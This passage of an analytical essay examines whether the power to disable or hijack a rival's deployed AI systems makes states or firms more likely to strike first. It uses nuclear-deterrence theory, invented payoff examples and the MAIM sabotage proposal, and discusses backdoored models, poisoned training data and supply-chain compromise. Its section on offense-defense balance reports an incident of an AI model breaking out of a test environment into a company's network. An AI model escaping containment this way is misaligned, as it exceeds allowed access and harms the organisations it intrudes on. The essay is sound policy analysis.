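# Strategic stability and the power to disable or take over another party's deployed AI systems

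## What it means to disable or take over another party's AI

A disabling capability is the power to stop another party's deployed AI system from working, temporarily or permanently. A cloud provider uses this power when it ends a foreign ministry's access to a language model. The ministry knows within minutes, and the provider can restore the service as easily as it ended it. A takeover capability is the power to make such a system follow one's own instructions, openly or unnoticed. An intruder comes close to having this power when they alter a drone fleet's targeting software so that it mistakes civilian trucks for missile launchers. The drones keep flying, and their operators may not learn of the change until they see the wreckage.

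Governments, armies and firms now depend on AI systems that others built and often still run. Strategists want to know whether the power to disable or take over those systems makes conflict more likely, either by tempting the holder to strike early or by frightening the exposed party into doing so. Hardly anyone has studied this question directly for AI. Most of the concepts come from nuclear strategy, and the closest research concerns cyber operations against military command systems.

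### Four effects and four routes

An attacker or supplier can affect an AI system in four ways. Cutting off access leaves the system running but stops a particular user from using it. Shutting it down stops it for everyone who relies on it. Corrupting its outputs leaves it running but makes its answers wrong. Taking control makes it carry out the attacker's instructions. Corruption is hard to classify. If the errors are random, the system is useless and the attacker has in effect disabled it. If the attacker chooses the errors, as in the drone case, corruption differs from takeover only in degree.

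The easiest way to cause any of these effects is through supplier control, the power over a system that comes from providing its model, cloud service, updates, licence or chips. According to a law-firm article carried in 2026 by Mondaq, a legal-news site, third-party data centres host nearly all current AI, so a "kill switch" can be as simple as disconnecting a user or closing the data centre. Even when the model is hosted in the customer's own country, a foreign company can stop the service if it can still connect to the machines. Software on the customer's own premises is harder to stop, because the supplier needs a channel into the device that the customer has not blocked. Models with published weights are the main exception, because a customer that has downloaded one and runs it on its own hardware no longer depends on the developer, though it still had to get its chips from a supplier.

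Chips are a separate route because a hardware feature can work even on machines that the customer owns and keeps off the internet. For example, a manufacturer could build in a licence that lapses unless renewed, or a check on the chip's location. If the manufacturer hides the feature, it is a backdoor, meaning a hidden feature of a model, program or chip that lets someone who knows of it change what the system does.

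Covert intrusion needs no commercial relationship. The intruder may break into a running system or compromise the supply chain by planting a flaw in a component or in training data before the buyer receives it. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) judges that an attack compromising many weapons at once through their semiconductors would be the most dangerous kind of cyberattack on a nuclear arsenal. She also judges it the hardest, since it would take years of planning.

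Physical attack covers data centres, their power and cooling, and the cables and satellites that connect them to users. These connections matter as much as the data centres, because soldiers would lose any AI service they reached over a disabled network. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, recalls the cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network in the first hours of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which was probably an attempt to cut off the Ukrainian military's satellite communications. Bombing a ground station would have a similar effect.

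The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Route | Cutting off access | Shutting down | Corrupting outputs | Taking control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier control | The provider closes a ministry's account | The provider withdraws the model from all customers | An update lowers the model's accuracy on chosen tasks | New hidden instructions make an AI agent send its files to the supplier |
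| Features built into chips | Chips stop working for buyers outside a permitted country | A licence lapses and a whole data centre stops | A hidden circuit adds errors to calculations after a trigger | A backdoor lets an outsider load a different model |
| Covert intrusion or supply-chain compromise | An intruder deletes a ministry's login credentials | An intruder wipes the model from its servers | Doctored training images make drones misread a vehicle | An intruder with stolen credentials gives a drone fleet new orders |
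| Physical attack | Divers cut the cable between a ministry and a foreign data centre | A missile destroys the data centre | – | – |

Two cells stay empty because explosives and cable cutters can stop a machine but cannot steer it.

### Properties that bear on stability

Two capabilities in the same cell of that table can have very different consequences for peace, depending largely on whether the target knows about them. If a ministry's contract says the provider may suspend the service, the ministry can plan for a suspension. An army that doesn't know about a backdoor in its drones may suspect that something of the kind exists, but it can't plan for that particular backdoor. Schneider thinks such uncertainty can produce either complacency or anxiety, and nobody can predict which.

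A supplier can close one customer's account in minutes without affecting the others, provided it can tell its customers apart. The Mondaq article reports that when the US government ordered Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two models in 2026, the company had to switch both off for everyone because it could not separate those users from the rest. The people affected can therefore see an action as broad even when it was meant to be narrow.

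A capability also matters less if somebody can reverse its effects. A provider can reopen a closed account the same afternoon, while a destroyed data centre may take years to replace. Corruption is harder to reverse than it looks, because the operator must work out which copy of the model is clean before reloading it. Schneider also argues that even small manipulations of data could lead operators to distrust all of a system's output. She is writing about nuclear warning networks and has not measured the effect, but the same reasoning seems to apply to any system whose users cannot check its answers by hand.

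These capabilities also differ in whether they survive disclosure. A cloud provider can still cut off its customers after everyone knows it can, but a software flaw is useless once the target has repaired it. The provider can therefore make threats, whereas an intruder has to keep the flaw secret and can lose the use of it at any time to a routine update. Schneider cites the political scientists Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who argue for related reasons that cyber operations are cumbersome tools of coercion, because the means of attack are hard to create and maintain.

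The last property, the quality of the fallback, belongs to the target rather than the weapon. A fallback is a way to carry on a task, using people or a separate system, when the AI no longer works or its users no longer trust it. How good it is depends partly on how long it has to last. The Mondaq article imagines an accountancy practice that lets an AI agent take on all new clients. The firm could tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

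The effect of an attack also depends on how concentrated the systems are. Schneider finds that modern sensor networks can lose many individual sensors without much harm, because an attacker would need a separate way into each type. But these networks send their data through a few large processing hubs, where a single attack could blind the whole network. Buying many sensors from one vendor creates the same weakness. Applied to AI, her argument implies that ten ministries using differently branded assistants can't rely on each other as backups if all the assistants run on one company's model.

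### Strategic stability

The modern idea that a weapon's design can make war more likely, whatever its owner intends, dates from the late 1950s. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), written at the American defence think tank RAND, argued that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second", which means having weapons that could survive an enemy's first attack. This challenged the common view that neither superpower would dare to attack once both had hydrogen bombs. One commentator thought ten bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would first have to survive, and he put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million, even with dispersal and blast shelters.

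That phrase became second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliating force has to clear. It must operate affordably and safely in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy the target. Making and communicating the decision depends on the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders, now called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An enemy who could disable NC3 could prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles.

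The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) that a balance is stable "only when neither, in striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back". He compared an unstable balance to two gunfighters who can each kill the other. Whoever draws first lives, so each may shoot in what he sincerely regards as self-defence. If both were sure to live long enough to return fire with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing early. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could reason their way into a war like this, with each one's fear feeding the other's. A party's first-strike incentive is the gain it expects from attacking before its rival does, compared with waiting.

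Strategists have never agreed on how broadly to define "strategic stability." Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three uses, from narrowest to broadest: the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and peaceful and harmonious relations in general. He prefers an even narrower definition than the first, and Wan still uses a narrow nuclear definition taken from him. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, defines stability more broadly, as a situation in which two sides that both wish to avoid war feel no pressure to strike pre-emptively, even in a crisis. He accepts that the concept applies in principle beyond nuclear weapons. Most AI systems have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so only a broad definition fits them. In this sense,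 strategic stability is a condition in which no party feels pressure to attack first or to escalate, even in a crisis.

Strategic stability includes crisis stability, which concerns pressure to act now, and arms-race stability, which concerns pressure to build. Acton treats both as the same phenomenon on different timescales: how a state responds when it fears for the survival of its forces. Within hours or days, it can fire them or raise their alert level. China's defence minister raised the alert level in October 1969 when he feared a Soviet nuclear attack. Within months, a state can move weapons it already has; Acton counts Soviet worries about an American first strike among the reasons why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. Over years, it can build new ones. A state that fears for its AI has a similar range of responses. In a crisis, it might use its AI-dependent forces while they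 still work. Over several years, it might pay for domestic chips and duplicate data centres, which pose little threat to others, or for its own means of disabling the rival's systems, which would threaten the rival.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, disputes on historical grounds that the framework explains wars. It argues that wars that began mainly because of surprise, accident or military timetables are very hard to find, and that most historians now regard even 1914 as the product of deliberate political choices. Acton had already conceded most of a similar complaint, writing that politics causes crises but that the stability of forces matters once a crisis is under way. That seems the right way to apply the concept to AI as well. It can help show whether a given power to disable would add pressure in a confrontation between, say,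 China and the United States, but not whether the confrontation will happen.

### Three paths to war

Schneider describes three ways a conflict can turn nuclear, and the same distinctions apply to lesser kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a government decides that more force will serve its aims. It might switch off a rival's command software to open an invasion, or strike early because it expects to lose its own. Inadvertent escalation results from ordinary fighting. The political scientist Barry Posen, whom Schneider quotes, calls it "neither a purposeful act of policy nor an accident". For example, an attacker might disable a data centre to slow the enemy's supply convoys without knowing that it also processes missile warnings (an instance of entanglement), and the enemy might mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear strike. In accidental escalation, nobody chooses to use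 the weapon. An order goes astray or a safety mechanism fails, most likely when forces are on high alert and field commanders already have authority to fire.

Schneider associates deliberate escalation with attacks on a state's control over its forces, and inadvertent escalation with attacks on its understanding of what is happening. She considers manipulated data the worst case, and writes that it could make the chance of accidental nuclear use extraordinarily high. She gives no estimate, though, and her own reading of the record suggests a lower risk, because people have so far been, if anything, too cautious about acting on nuclear alarms.

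The best-known false alarm fits none of the three paths well. In 1983, as Horowitz recounts, the Soviet Union's Oko warning system showed American missiles approaching, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. If he had believed the warning and his superiors had fired, they would have done so deliberately, outside any conventional war, because of a machine's error. An outsider could produce the same situation by corrupting the outputs of an AI warning system. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train such a system on simulated data, because they lack data from real nuclear attacks, and that hackers might be able to deceive it.

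The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that military AI outside nuclear systems can also shorten the time for decisions, and that opaque recommendations can bias a commander towards acting. Horowitz accepts that there is too little evidence for an empirical conclusion, since militaries have barely begun to put AI into nuclear systems. His best guess is that states confident of their second-strike capability will take fewer dangerous risks with AI. Something similar should hold for states that fear losing their AI. If a force can fight on or retaliate without it, using a fallback that its crews have practised, an enemy gains less by attacking the AI first, and the force has less reason to hurry.

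### Relations between companies

Companies hold much of the power to disable AI, but the idea of strategic stability applies only in part to competition between them. A developer that rents computing power from a competitor may lose it when it needs it most, and a supplier may cut off a customer that it expects to become a rival. But the damage is lost revenue or, at worst, bankruptcy, and a firm can usually survive waiting a day to see what the other does. A court can also award compensation afterwards, although perhaps less often than customers assume. The Mondaq article quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits and disclaim liability for the consequences.

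Second-strike capability has no close counterpart when one firm cuts off another's AI model. The firm that loses its model can retaliate in kind only if the other firm depends on it for something. The arms-race half of strategic stability applies better, since firms respond to dependence over years by signing second suppliers or designing their own chips. A commercial cut-off can also become an act of state. If a government orders it, or if the customer is an army, the target will probably blame the supplier's government, regardless of the contract's terms.

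### Deployed systems and systems in training

Disabling a deployed AI system immediately stops work it is doing for someone, while sabotaging a system in training delays what it might do later. Much of the literature on AI and conflict between states is about sabotaging training, including the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. A state that attacks a training project is worried about a rival's power in a year or two and usually has time to negotiate first. Attacks on deployed systems are meant to weaken the rival right away, perhaps hours before a battle, and may stop hospitals and ministries along with the army. Even if sabotaging training deters a race for dominance, it would take further argument to show whether the power to shut down working systems keeps a crisis calm.

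The line between attacking a model in training and attacking a deployed one can blur. A data centre may train a new model while also serving millions of users, so a missile strike meant to stop the training would also disrupt service to those users. An attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning training data acts during training, but the harm comes only when people use the model, so such backdoors belong with attacks on deployed systems.

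## Theory: when the power to disable rewards striking first

The power to disable a rival's AI tempts a state to attack early only if it improves the odds of winning by enough, and that threshold depends on how likely the state thinks its rival is to attack. Nobody has measured the real quantities, so the example below is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### An invented example

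States A and B quarrel over a prize worth 100 to the winner of a war. In peace they share it equally, so peace is worth 50 to each. Each side loses 20 by fighting, whoever wins. W1 is the expected value of striking first, and W2 is the expected value of being struck first. If neither side can disable the other's AI, striking first brings no advantage. Each side then wins half the time, and W1 and W2 both equal 50 − 20 = 30.

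A doesn't know what B intends, and believes with probability q that B is about to strike. If A strikes, it gets W1. If it waits, it gets W2 with probability q and otherwise keeps its 50. Striking pays when W1 is greater than q × W2 + (1 − q) × 50, which rearranges to:

q > (50 − W1) / (50 − W2)

The same calculation applies to B. When W1 and W2 are both 30, the right-hand side is 1, which no probability can exceed, so even a state certain of being attacked gains nothing by striking first. The table shows what happens when both states acquire a power to disable that works for whichever strikes first.

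| Situation | First striker's chance of winning | W1 | W2 | Striking pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disabling capability | 50% | 30 | 30 | 1 (never) |
| Disabling capability against good fallbacks | 55% | 35 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Strong capability that works half the time | 57.5% | 37.5 | 22.5 | 0.45 |
| Strong capability | 65% | 45 | 15 | 0.14 |
| Very strong capability | 75% | 55 | 5 | Any value (always) |

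Raising the first striker's chance of winning from 55% to 65% cuts the threshold for attacking from 0.6 to 0.14, so a suspicion of about one in seven that the rival will strike is enough to justify an attack. The drop is steep because the greater advantage both raises the first striker's payoff and lowers the payoff of a side that waits and is attacked. B has the same threshold, and A knows it, so A has to consider whether B might think A is frightened enough to strike. Schelling described this spiral of fear in 1958. At 75%, striking first pays off even without that fear, because attacking a peaceful rival is worth 55 and peace is worth only 50.

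An unreliable capability gives a state less incentive to strike first. If the strong capability works only half the time, the first striker's chance of winning averages 57.5% and the threshold rises back to about 0.45. The formula also assumes that a state that decides to strike always strikes first. If instead two states that both intend to strike are equally likely to be first, the thresholds become 0.75 with good fallbacks and 0.25 with the strong capability, but the order of the cases stays the same.

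Often only one side will have such a capability. Suppose A has the strong capability, which works only if A moves first, and B has none. A's threshold is then 0.25. B's also falls, from 1 to about 0.57, because striking early lets B use its AI-dependent forces before it loses them. If B responds by acquiring the same capability, both thresholds drop to 0.14. If B instead invests in good fallbacks that reduce A's chance of winning to 55%, the thresholds rise to 0.75 for A and 0.8 for B. On these numbers, B gives both sides less reason to attack by learning to fight without the AI, and more reason by matching A's capability.

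### What the example leaves out

The model's largest omission is nuclear retaliation. If retaliation raised each side's loss from war from 20 to 500, a state with the very strong capability would strike first only if it put the chance of being attacked above about 0.9. But a first strike that also stopped the victim's launch orders would spare the striker most of that loss, which is why so much of the theory concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

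The formula also compares averages and ignores attitudes to risk. A cautious government might fear any war and wait longer than the formula implies, or it might fear being caught unprepared and strike sooner. Leaders in a crisis also have to guess both q and the odds of winning. Schneider cites a wargame study she co-authored as a sign that holding a cyber exploit breeds overconfidence. She thinks this is especially dangerous when the exploit threatens a rival's ability to retaliate.

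Researchers disagree about how much of an advantage AI itself gives attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects of AI on hacking and cyber conflict, some helping attackers and others helping defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives one reason attackers may gain more. The best models are expensive to run, so a defender may not be able to afford them for everything it must protect, while an attacker can concentrate them on one weak spot.

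The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will benefit in the short term and defenders in the long term. It cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost at once, with the help of its own AI agents. One case can't establish that the forecast is right, but if it is, a state with an offensive lead would expect to lose that lead and so would have a reason to use it soon. The one-round example doesn't capture this incentive.

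### Secret advantages and misjudged strength

Both states in the example know the odds, but with cyber weapons they often won't, because of what Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call the cyber commitment problem. A state can parade a nuclear missile without weakening it, since the enemy can do little to stop it. With a software flaw, a threat detailed enough to convince the target also reveals what to patch, and a vague threat sounds like a bluff. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that such weapons are useful for winning a conflict but not for warning an adversary.

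Their argument draws on the theory that wars start when two sides expect different results from fighting. In the invented example, suppose A secretly acquires the very strong capability. War is now worth 55 to A, so it demands 60 of the 100. B thinks the odds are still even and that war would be worth only 30 to A, so it takes the demand for a bluff and refuses. If B had known the truth, it would have accepted, because the settlement would have left it 40 and a war that A starts is worth only 5 to B. But A can't prove its strength without showing B what to repair, so they go to war although both would have preferred the deal.

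Earlier writers concentrated on a target that discovers an intrusion into its nuclear command system and fires before it loses the chance. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but argue that bad news about the balance of power might equally persuade the target to compromise. They worry more about a target that never discovers the intrusion and keeps making threats it can no longer carry out. If the target finds the intrusion and repairs the damage, the old balance returns, but the target has learned something alarming about its rival's intentions and the quarrel gets worse. Even a false alarm can have these effects, which gives an attacker a reason to fake one.

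Gartzke and Lindsay expect the greatest danger between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state can break into the weak one's systems, and the weak one may not notice before it takes a crisis to the brink of war. Allies add to the confusion, because a government under another's nuclear protection may take risks that it would avoid if it knew about gaps in that protection. Gartzke and Lindsay still describe the overall risk of nuclear war as tiny and the increase as slight, worth attention mainly because a nuclear war would be so terrible.

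Covert intrusion into AI systems has the same commitment problem. Supplier control mostly avoids this problem because a provider can openly threaten a cut-off, so both sides can take the threat into account before they fight.

Hidden chip features fall in between, because the victim may know about an implant and still be unable to remove it during a crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for this exception, but add that a concession won with a temporary advantage may last only as long as the advantage. Any scheme that relies on threats of covert sabotage to deter a rival, as MAIM partly does, must solve the same problem.

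### Why uncertainty may breed restraint

Borghard and Lonergan, who doubt that cyber operations are much use for coercion, make a more reassuring argument. As Schneider summarises it, attackers who can't be sure what a cyber operation will do have a reason to hold back. A general planning an invasion will hesitate to rely on a weapon that may fail when he needs it. In the invented example, this is the case where the capability works half the time and the threshold rises from 0.14 to 0.45.

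Schneider reports that the record so far favours the optimists. Studies of large collections of cyber incidents, hacking during conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments have not found that cyber operations are associated with more violent crises, and in some cases the operations seem to have calmed crises. She lists several explanations: the physical effects are slight, people do not react to a hacked network as they do to a bombed one, and military and civilian users often depend on the same systems, so an attacker may hurt itself. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, adds that an intruder who wants to keep reading a rival's files has good reason not to break anything.

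Most of the operations in that record did little damage, however, so they are weak evidence of how a government would react to losing the AI its forces fight with. The argument also accounts for only the attacker's uncertainty, but the target is uncertain too. Suppose fear of hidden malware leads the target to put the chance of an attack at 0.5 rather than 0.1. That exceeds even the higher threshold of 0.45, so the weapon's unreliability no longer protects against a first strike.

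Borghard and Lonergan's reasoning is also harder to apply to suppliers. A company that hosts a model knows that it can switch it off and roughly what will stop. The prospect of losing other customers, who would see the shutdown, is more likely to restrain it. Supplier control therefore lacks much of the secrecy that worries Gartzke and Lindsay and much of the doubt that reassures Borghard and Lonergan. Its effect on stability depends heavily on the customer's fallback. The threat is public either way, but a good fallback makes it weak. A customer with no fallback faces a strong threat and may act before the supplier, or the supplier's government, carries it out.

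### Centralised networks and shared models

Schneider tries to reconcile the pessimists and the optimists by looking at how the target has built its network. She starts from percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks break up as they lose parts. A network of many small nodes with many paths between them can survive losses that would cripple one built around a few large hubs. Governments build hubs anyway because they are cheaper, faster and easier to control. A state also has strong reasons to want only a few places from which anyone can order a nuclear launch.

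A hub makes deliberate escalation more attractive because the attacker can be fairly sure of doing lasting damage across the whole network. Schneider argues that the temptation is greatest when the state separates its nuclear hub from its conventional forces, which most writers recommend as a safety measure, because the attacker then knows exactly what it is hitting.

If nuclear and conventional forces share a hub, she expects inadvertent escalation instead, because the hub is a tempting target in a conventional war. Spreading the shared functions over many small nodes makes each one a less valuable target, but it also makes the network so complicated that neither side can predict what an attack will do, and accidental use becomes the main worry. Many small nodes that serve only nuclear forces would be the safest design but also the most expensive and least efficient.

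Schneider last considers what an attacker does once inside. Cutting the power or cooling to an intelligence centre would usually have a short effect, because these centres have generators and manual backups. The attacker would have to follow up at once, so such disruption mostly suits a state that has already decided to strike. Altering the data can do more harm with less effort, because operators who no longer trust their screens may still have to make decisions about nuclear weapons. An attack through the chip supply chain might be as dangerous if it worked, but Schneider ranks attacks on data first once she takes likelihood into account.

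Schneider derives these hypotheses from network theory and from public descriptions of nuclear forces, mainly American, and does not test them against a set of crises. They fit military AI well, because AI encourages centralisation. An army might, for example, run a single model for its supply planners, intelligence analysts, drone units and a cell that checks missile warnings. Each would have a different application, but every request would go to the same model in two data centres.

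An enemy who can stop that model can expect to slow the whole army at once, and Schneider associates that kind of certainty with deliberate attack. Even if the enemy only wants to delay the supply convoys, stopping the model also takes away the warning cell's assistant, and the officers there have to guess why. If the enemy corrupts the model instead and one drone unit catches it making strange mistakes, the other users cannot tell whether the answers they are getting are sound. The analysts may throw away good intelligence, and the warning cell may ignore a real alarm or, without its usual cross-check, believe a false one.

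The army could protect the model against missiles and cut cables by putting copies in a hundred vehicles. By Schneider's argument, this would be a network of small nodes. But a backdoor in the model would be in all hundred copies, and one trigger could work on all of them, so the shared model would be a hub for this kind of attack even though the network has no physical hub. Lindsay recommends that designers of NC3 avoid such "technical monocultures" by mixing different systems, but warns that different systems are much harder to fit together. The imaginary army would have to pay for at least two models with different developers and training data, and use different models for the warning cell and the drones.

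### Entanglement and mistaken attacks

Entanglement is already common. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. The United States also uses some of its communication and early-warning systems for both nuclear and conventional war. In an earlier article, which Schneider quotes, Acton argued that each side in a US–Chinese or US–Russian war would have strong reasons to attack the other's shared systems simply to win the conventional fighting. These attacks could gradually degrade the nuclear command system of one or both sides, even if neither intended it.

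Acton's 2020 essay describes three ways cyber operations can lead a state to believe wrongly that its nuclear forces are under attack. The state may mistake spying in its networks for sabotage, since the same break-in can serve both purposes and the analysis takes time. Malware meant for a conventional system may spread to a nuclear one. The state may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998 the United States found intruders in its military networks while preparing to bomb Iraq, and the White House official Richard Clarke later said that officials had "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

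The possibility of an undetectable attack causes trouble even when no attack has occurred. Acton points out that a state that doubts its ability to detect a cyberattack can rationally conclude, without any evidence, that it might be under one. An ordinary malfunction then looks like sabotage, and operators who would otherwise be blamed for it may support that explanation. In the invented example, the rival's capability therefore raises q as well as W1.

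He doubts that an attacker could achieve much. He finds the idea of a "kill switch" that permanently shuts down a state's nuclear command fanciful, because the state would find other ways to send orders. The most an attacker could hope for is a "pause button", which is useful only to someone who attacks during the pause. Gartzke and Lindsay make the same point about Canopy Wing, an alleged American plan from the Cold War to jam and deceive Soviet command systems. The Soviet Union would soon have recovered and learned how it had been blinded, so the plan made sense only as the opening of a massive attack. For the same reason, the victim of a short outage has cause to fear an attack within hours. Disabling AI briefly does less harm than destroying it, but it may put both sides under more time pressure.

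Fear of being disabled can also push states towards dangerous fallbacks. Acton mentions that a nuclear-armed state might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised launch, in case hackers use them to block an authorised one, or might let junior officers fire without orders from the capital. Similarly, an army that expects to lose contact with its central AI model could train its crews to work by hand, or it could allow its drones to select targets on their own when the link goes down. Either would make an attack on the central model less rewarding, but only letting drones select targets would add a new risk of accidents.

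### Confidence in retaliation

Horowitz guesses that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI because they gain little from automation. A state that fears losing its forces in the first hour has more to gain from speed. He names North Korea and Pakistan as possible examples, and thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers may reflect its conventional weakness against the United States. Autocrats may also want automation because it reduces the risk that people will disobey orders.

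Horowitz writes about which states will take risks with their own AI, but his argument also has implications for attacks on that AI. The states most afraid of being disabled are the most likely to build command systems that depend on AI, which gives their enemies something new to disable and increases the fear. A state with a secure ability to retaliate avoids this cycle because it needs the automation less, and an enemy who disabled what automation it had would still face a nuclear response.

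AI might weaken that security by helping to find the weapons. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors could track mobile missile launchers, and seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters. Horowitz doubts that this will work well enough soon. The attacker would have to follow many launchers at once and pass their positions to its own weapons, and the launchers would have moved by the time those weapons arrived. If he is wrong, his reassuring argument about confident states is much weaker.

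Another possible difficulty is that Horowitz's argument depends on how confident states are, while Gartzke and Lindsay think states will usually underestimate how far rivals have already penetrated their systems. A government that wrongly trusts its second strike may well use AI cautiously, as Horowitz predicts, but still stand firm in a crisis when it ought to back down. Its confidence makes peace more likely only if its forces can survive an attack.

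### Defenders who intrude first

Defenders as well as attackers may have to break into networks, according to *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study concerns machine-learning systems that guard computer networks. An attacker can fool such a system with carefully designed inputs, but has to know how that particular system goes wrong. If the system is secret, the attacker may need to enter the developer's network long before any war to study the system or plant a flaw in it.

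The defender can't patch these weaknesses as it could those in ordinary software. It can retrain the system to resist one kind of deception, but researchers have found that such changes leave it open to other kinds. A later CSET study describes how hardening a malware detector against deception makes it worse at recognising new malware. Because the defender can't prepare for everything, it needs to know which deception its enemy has ready, and the surest way to find out is to look inside the enemy's network. If the enemy discovers the intrusion, it has no reason to believe that the defender was only trying to improve its own defences. And if the defender has seen how the enemy's machine-learning defences work, those defences are now easier to beat.

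CSET calls this forecast "necessarily speculative". Research on deceiving machine-learning systems supports the technical premise. It is much less certain that defenders would choose to break in, because they could instead use several different detectors, keep older tools without machine learning, or have people check important decisions. The argument is strongest where the defender has only one system and an attack seems close.

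In describing the commitment problem, Gartzke and Lindsay assume that a target can repair a flaw once it knows about it. But if flaws in AI models are as hard to fix as CSET believes, an attacker could demonstrate one openly and still be able to exploit it. That would make threats more credible and reduce the danger of secret advantages. It would also leave the target with a publicly known weakness, like a country whose bombers all stand on one airfield. A target that can retrain its model against that particular attack is better off, but only until the attacker finds another.

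### Whether takeover is worse than disabling

A disabling attack takes a system away from its owner, whereas a takeover also gives it to the attacker. The difference can be large. Suppose, in another invented case, that each side has 100 units of force, that AI controls 30 of them, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the forces still fighting. A first strike that disables the rival's 30 units leaves 100 against 70, and the striker wins 59% of the time. If the strike takes over those units instead, the balance is 130 against 70 and the striker wins 65% of the time. With the values used earlier, the threshold for striking is about 0.39 for disabling and 0.14 for takeover.

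Takeover also makes it harder to know who did what. Acton observes that cyber weapons can withhold information from decision-makers or feed them false information, as Stuxnet did when it showed the plant's operators reassuring readings while the centrifuges failed. An intruder who takes over an AI system that can act has more ways to mislead. If a hijacked drone sinks a neutral country's ship, that country will blame the drone's owner and will have the wreckage as evidence.

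During the Cold War, American strategists worried about "catalytic" war, in which China would fire on the superpowers and leave each to blame the other. Acton considers that fear absurd, because a nuclear war would have been a disaster for China too, but he thinks cyber operations make something similar plausible by mistake. Takeover would make it easier for a third party to start such a war deliberately, since it could make one rival's own weapons attack the other. A government that knows how easily this can happen may hold its fire while it investigates, but in a fast crisis it may not have time.

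Whoever controls an AI system can normally order it to stop, so the power to take over a system includes the power to disable it. If the two powers required the same resources and were equally reliable and secret, the power to take over would be worth at least as much to a first striker. This argument comes close to proving that takeover is always worse for stability, but the two powers may differ in these respects.

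In practice, disabling and takeover attacks will seldom be equally reliable. Stopping a drone fleet can be as simple as jamming its link, while redirecting it requires understanding its software and keeping the operators from noticing. If the takeover in the invented case works only half the time and otherwise achieves nothing, the striker wins 57.5% of the time and its threshold is 0.45. The disabling attack, which always works, has a threshold of 0.39 and is therefore more tempting.

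The function of the targeted system can matter more than whether the attacker disables it or takes it over. Shutting down a model that analyses missile warnings would frighten a nuclear state far more than hijacking its army's translation software. An intruder who took over an armed drone fleet could land it safely, which would do less harm than a shutdown that let the drones crash into a city.

Disabling an AI system and taking it over also tend to cause trouble in different ways. Disabling is usually visible, so the victim knows something is wrong and may hurry to use what still works. A hidden takeover leaves the victim calm and overconfident, the condition Gartzke and Lindsay fear most, until the system acts against its owner or somebody else. Much of this difference comes from secrecy. Dormant malware that can shut down an army's AI on command leaves that army just as misinformed about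 its own strength as a hidden takeover would.

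## Theory: whether a mutual power to sabotage AI deters

The invented states A and B became quicker to attack once each could disable the other's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about AI that is still in development. It argues that if China and the United States can each wreck the other's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, neither will dare to build it alone. The paper calls this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

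### The argument

The only state with superintelligence could invent weapons far faster than its rivals, and one of them might neutralize the rivals' nuclear deterrent. If the state lost control of the system, both it and its rivals could be destroyed. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect the state to keep control.

Rivals could also see a bid for AI dominance coming. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. The same weaknesses make sabotage feasible, and a powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance gains little by making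 one, and may prefer to keep pace with them or negotiate.

Hendrycks and his co-authors offer this both as a forecast and as advice. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the forecast into three claims and gives each a probability based on personal judgement. The claims are that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (70%), that China would then attack in ways that delayed American AI by at least six months (60%), and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three claims are true.

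### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to start with espionage and take harsher steps if milder ones fail. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Step | Effect on an AI project | Effect on people using AI in the same data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies copy research plans and estimate progress | None |
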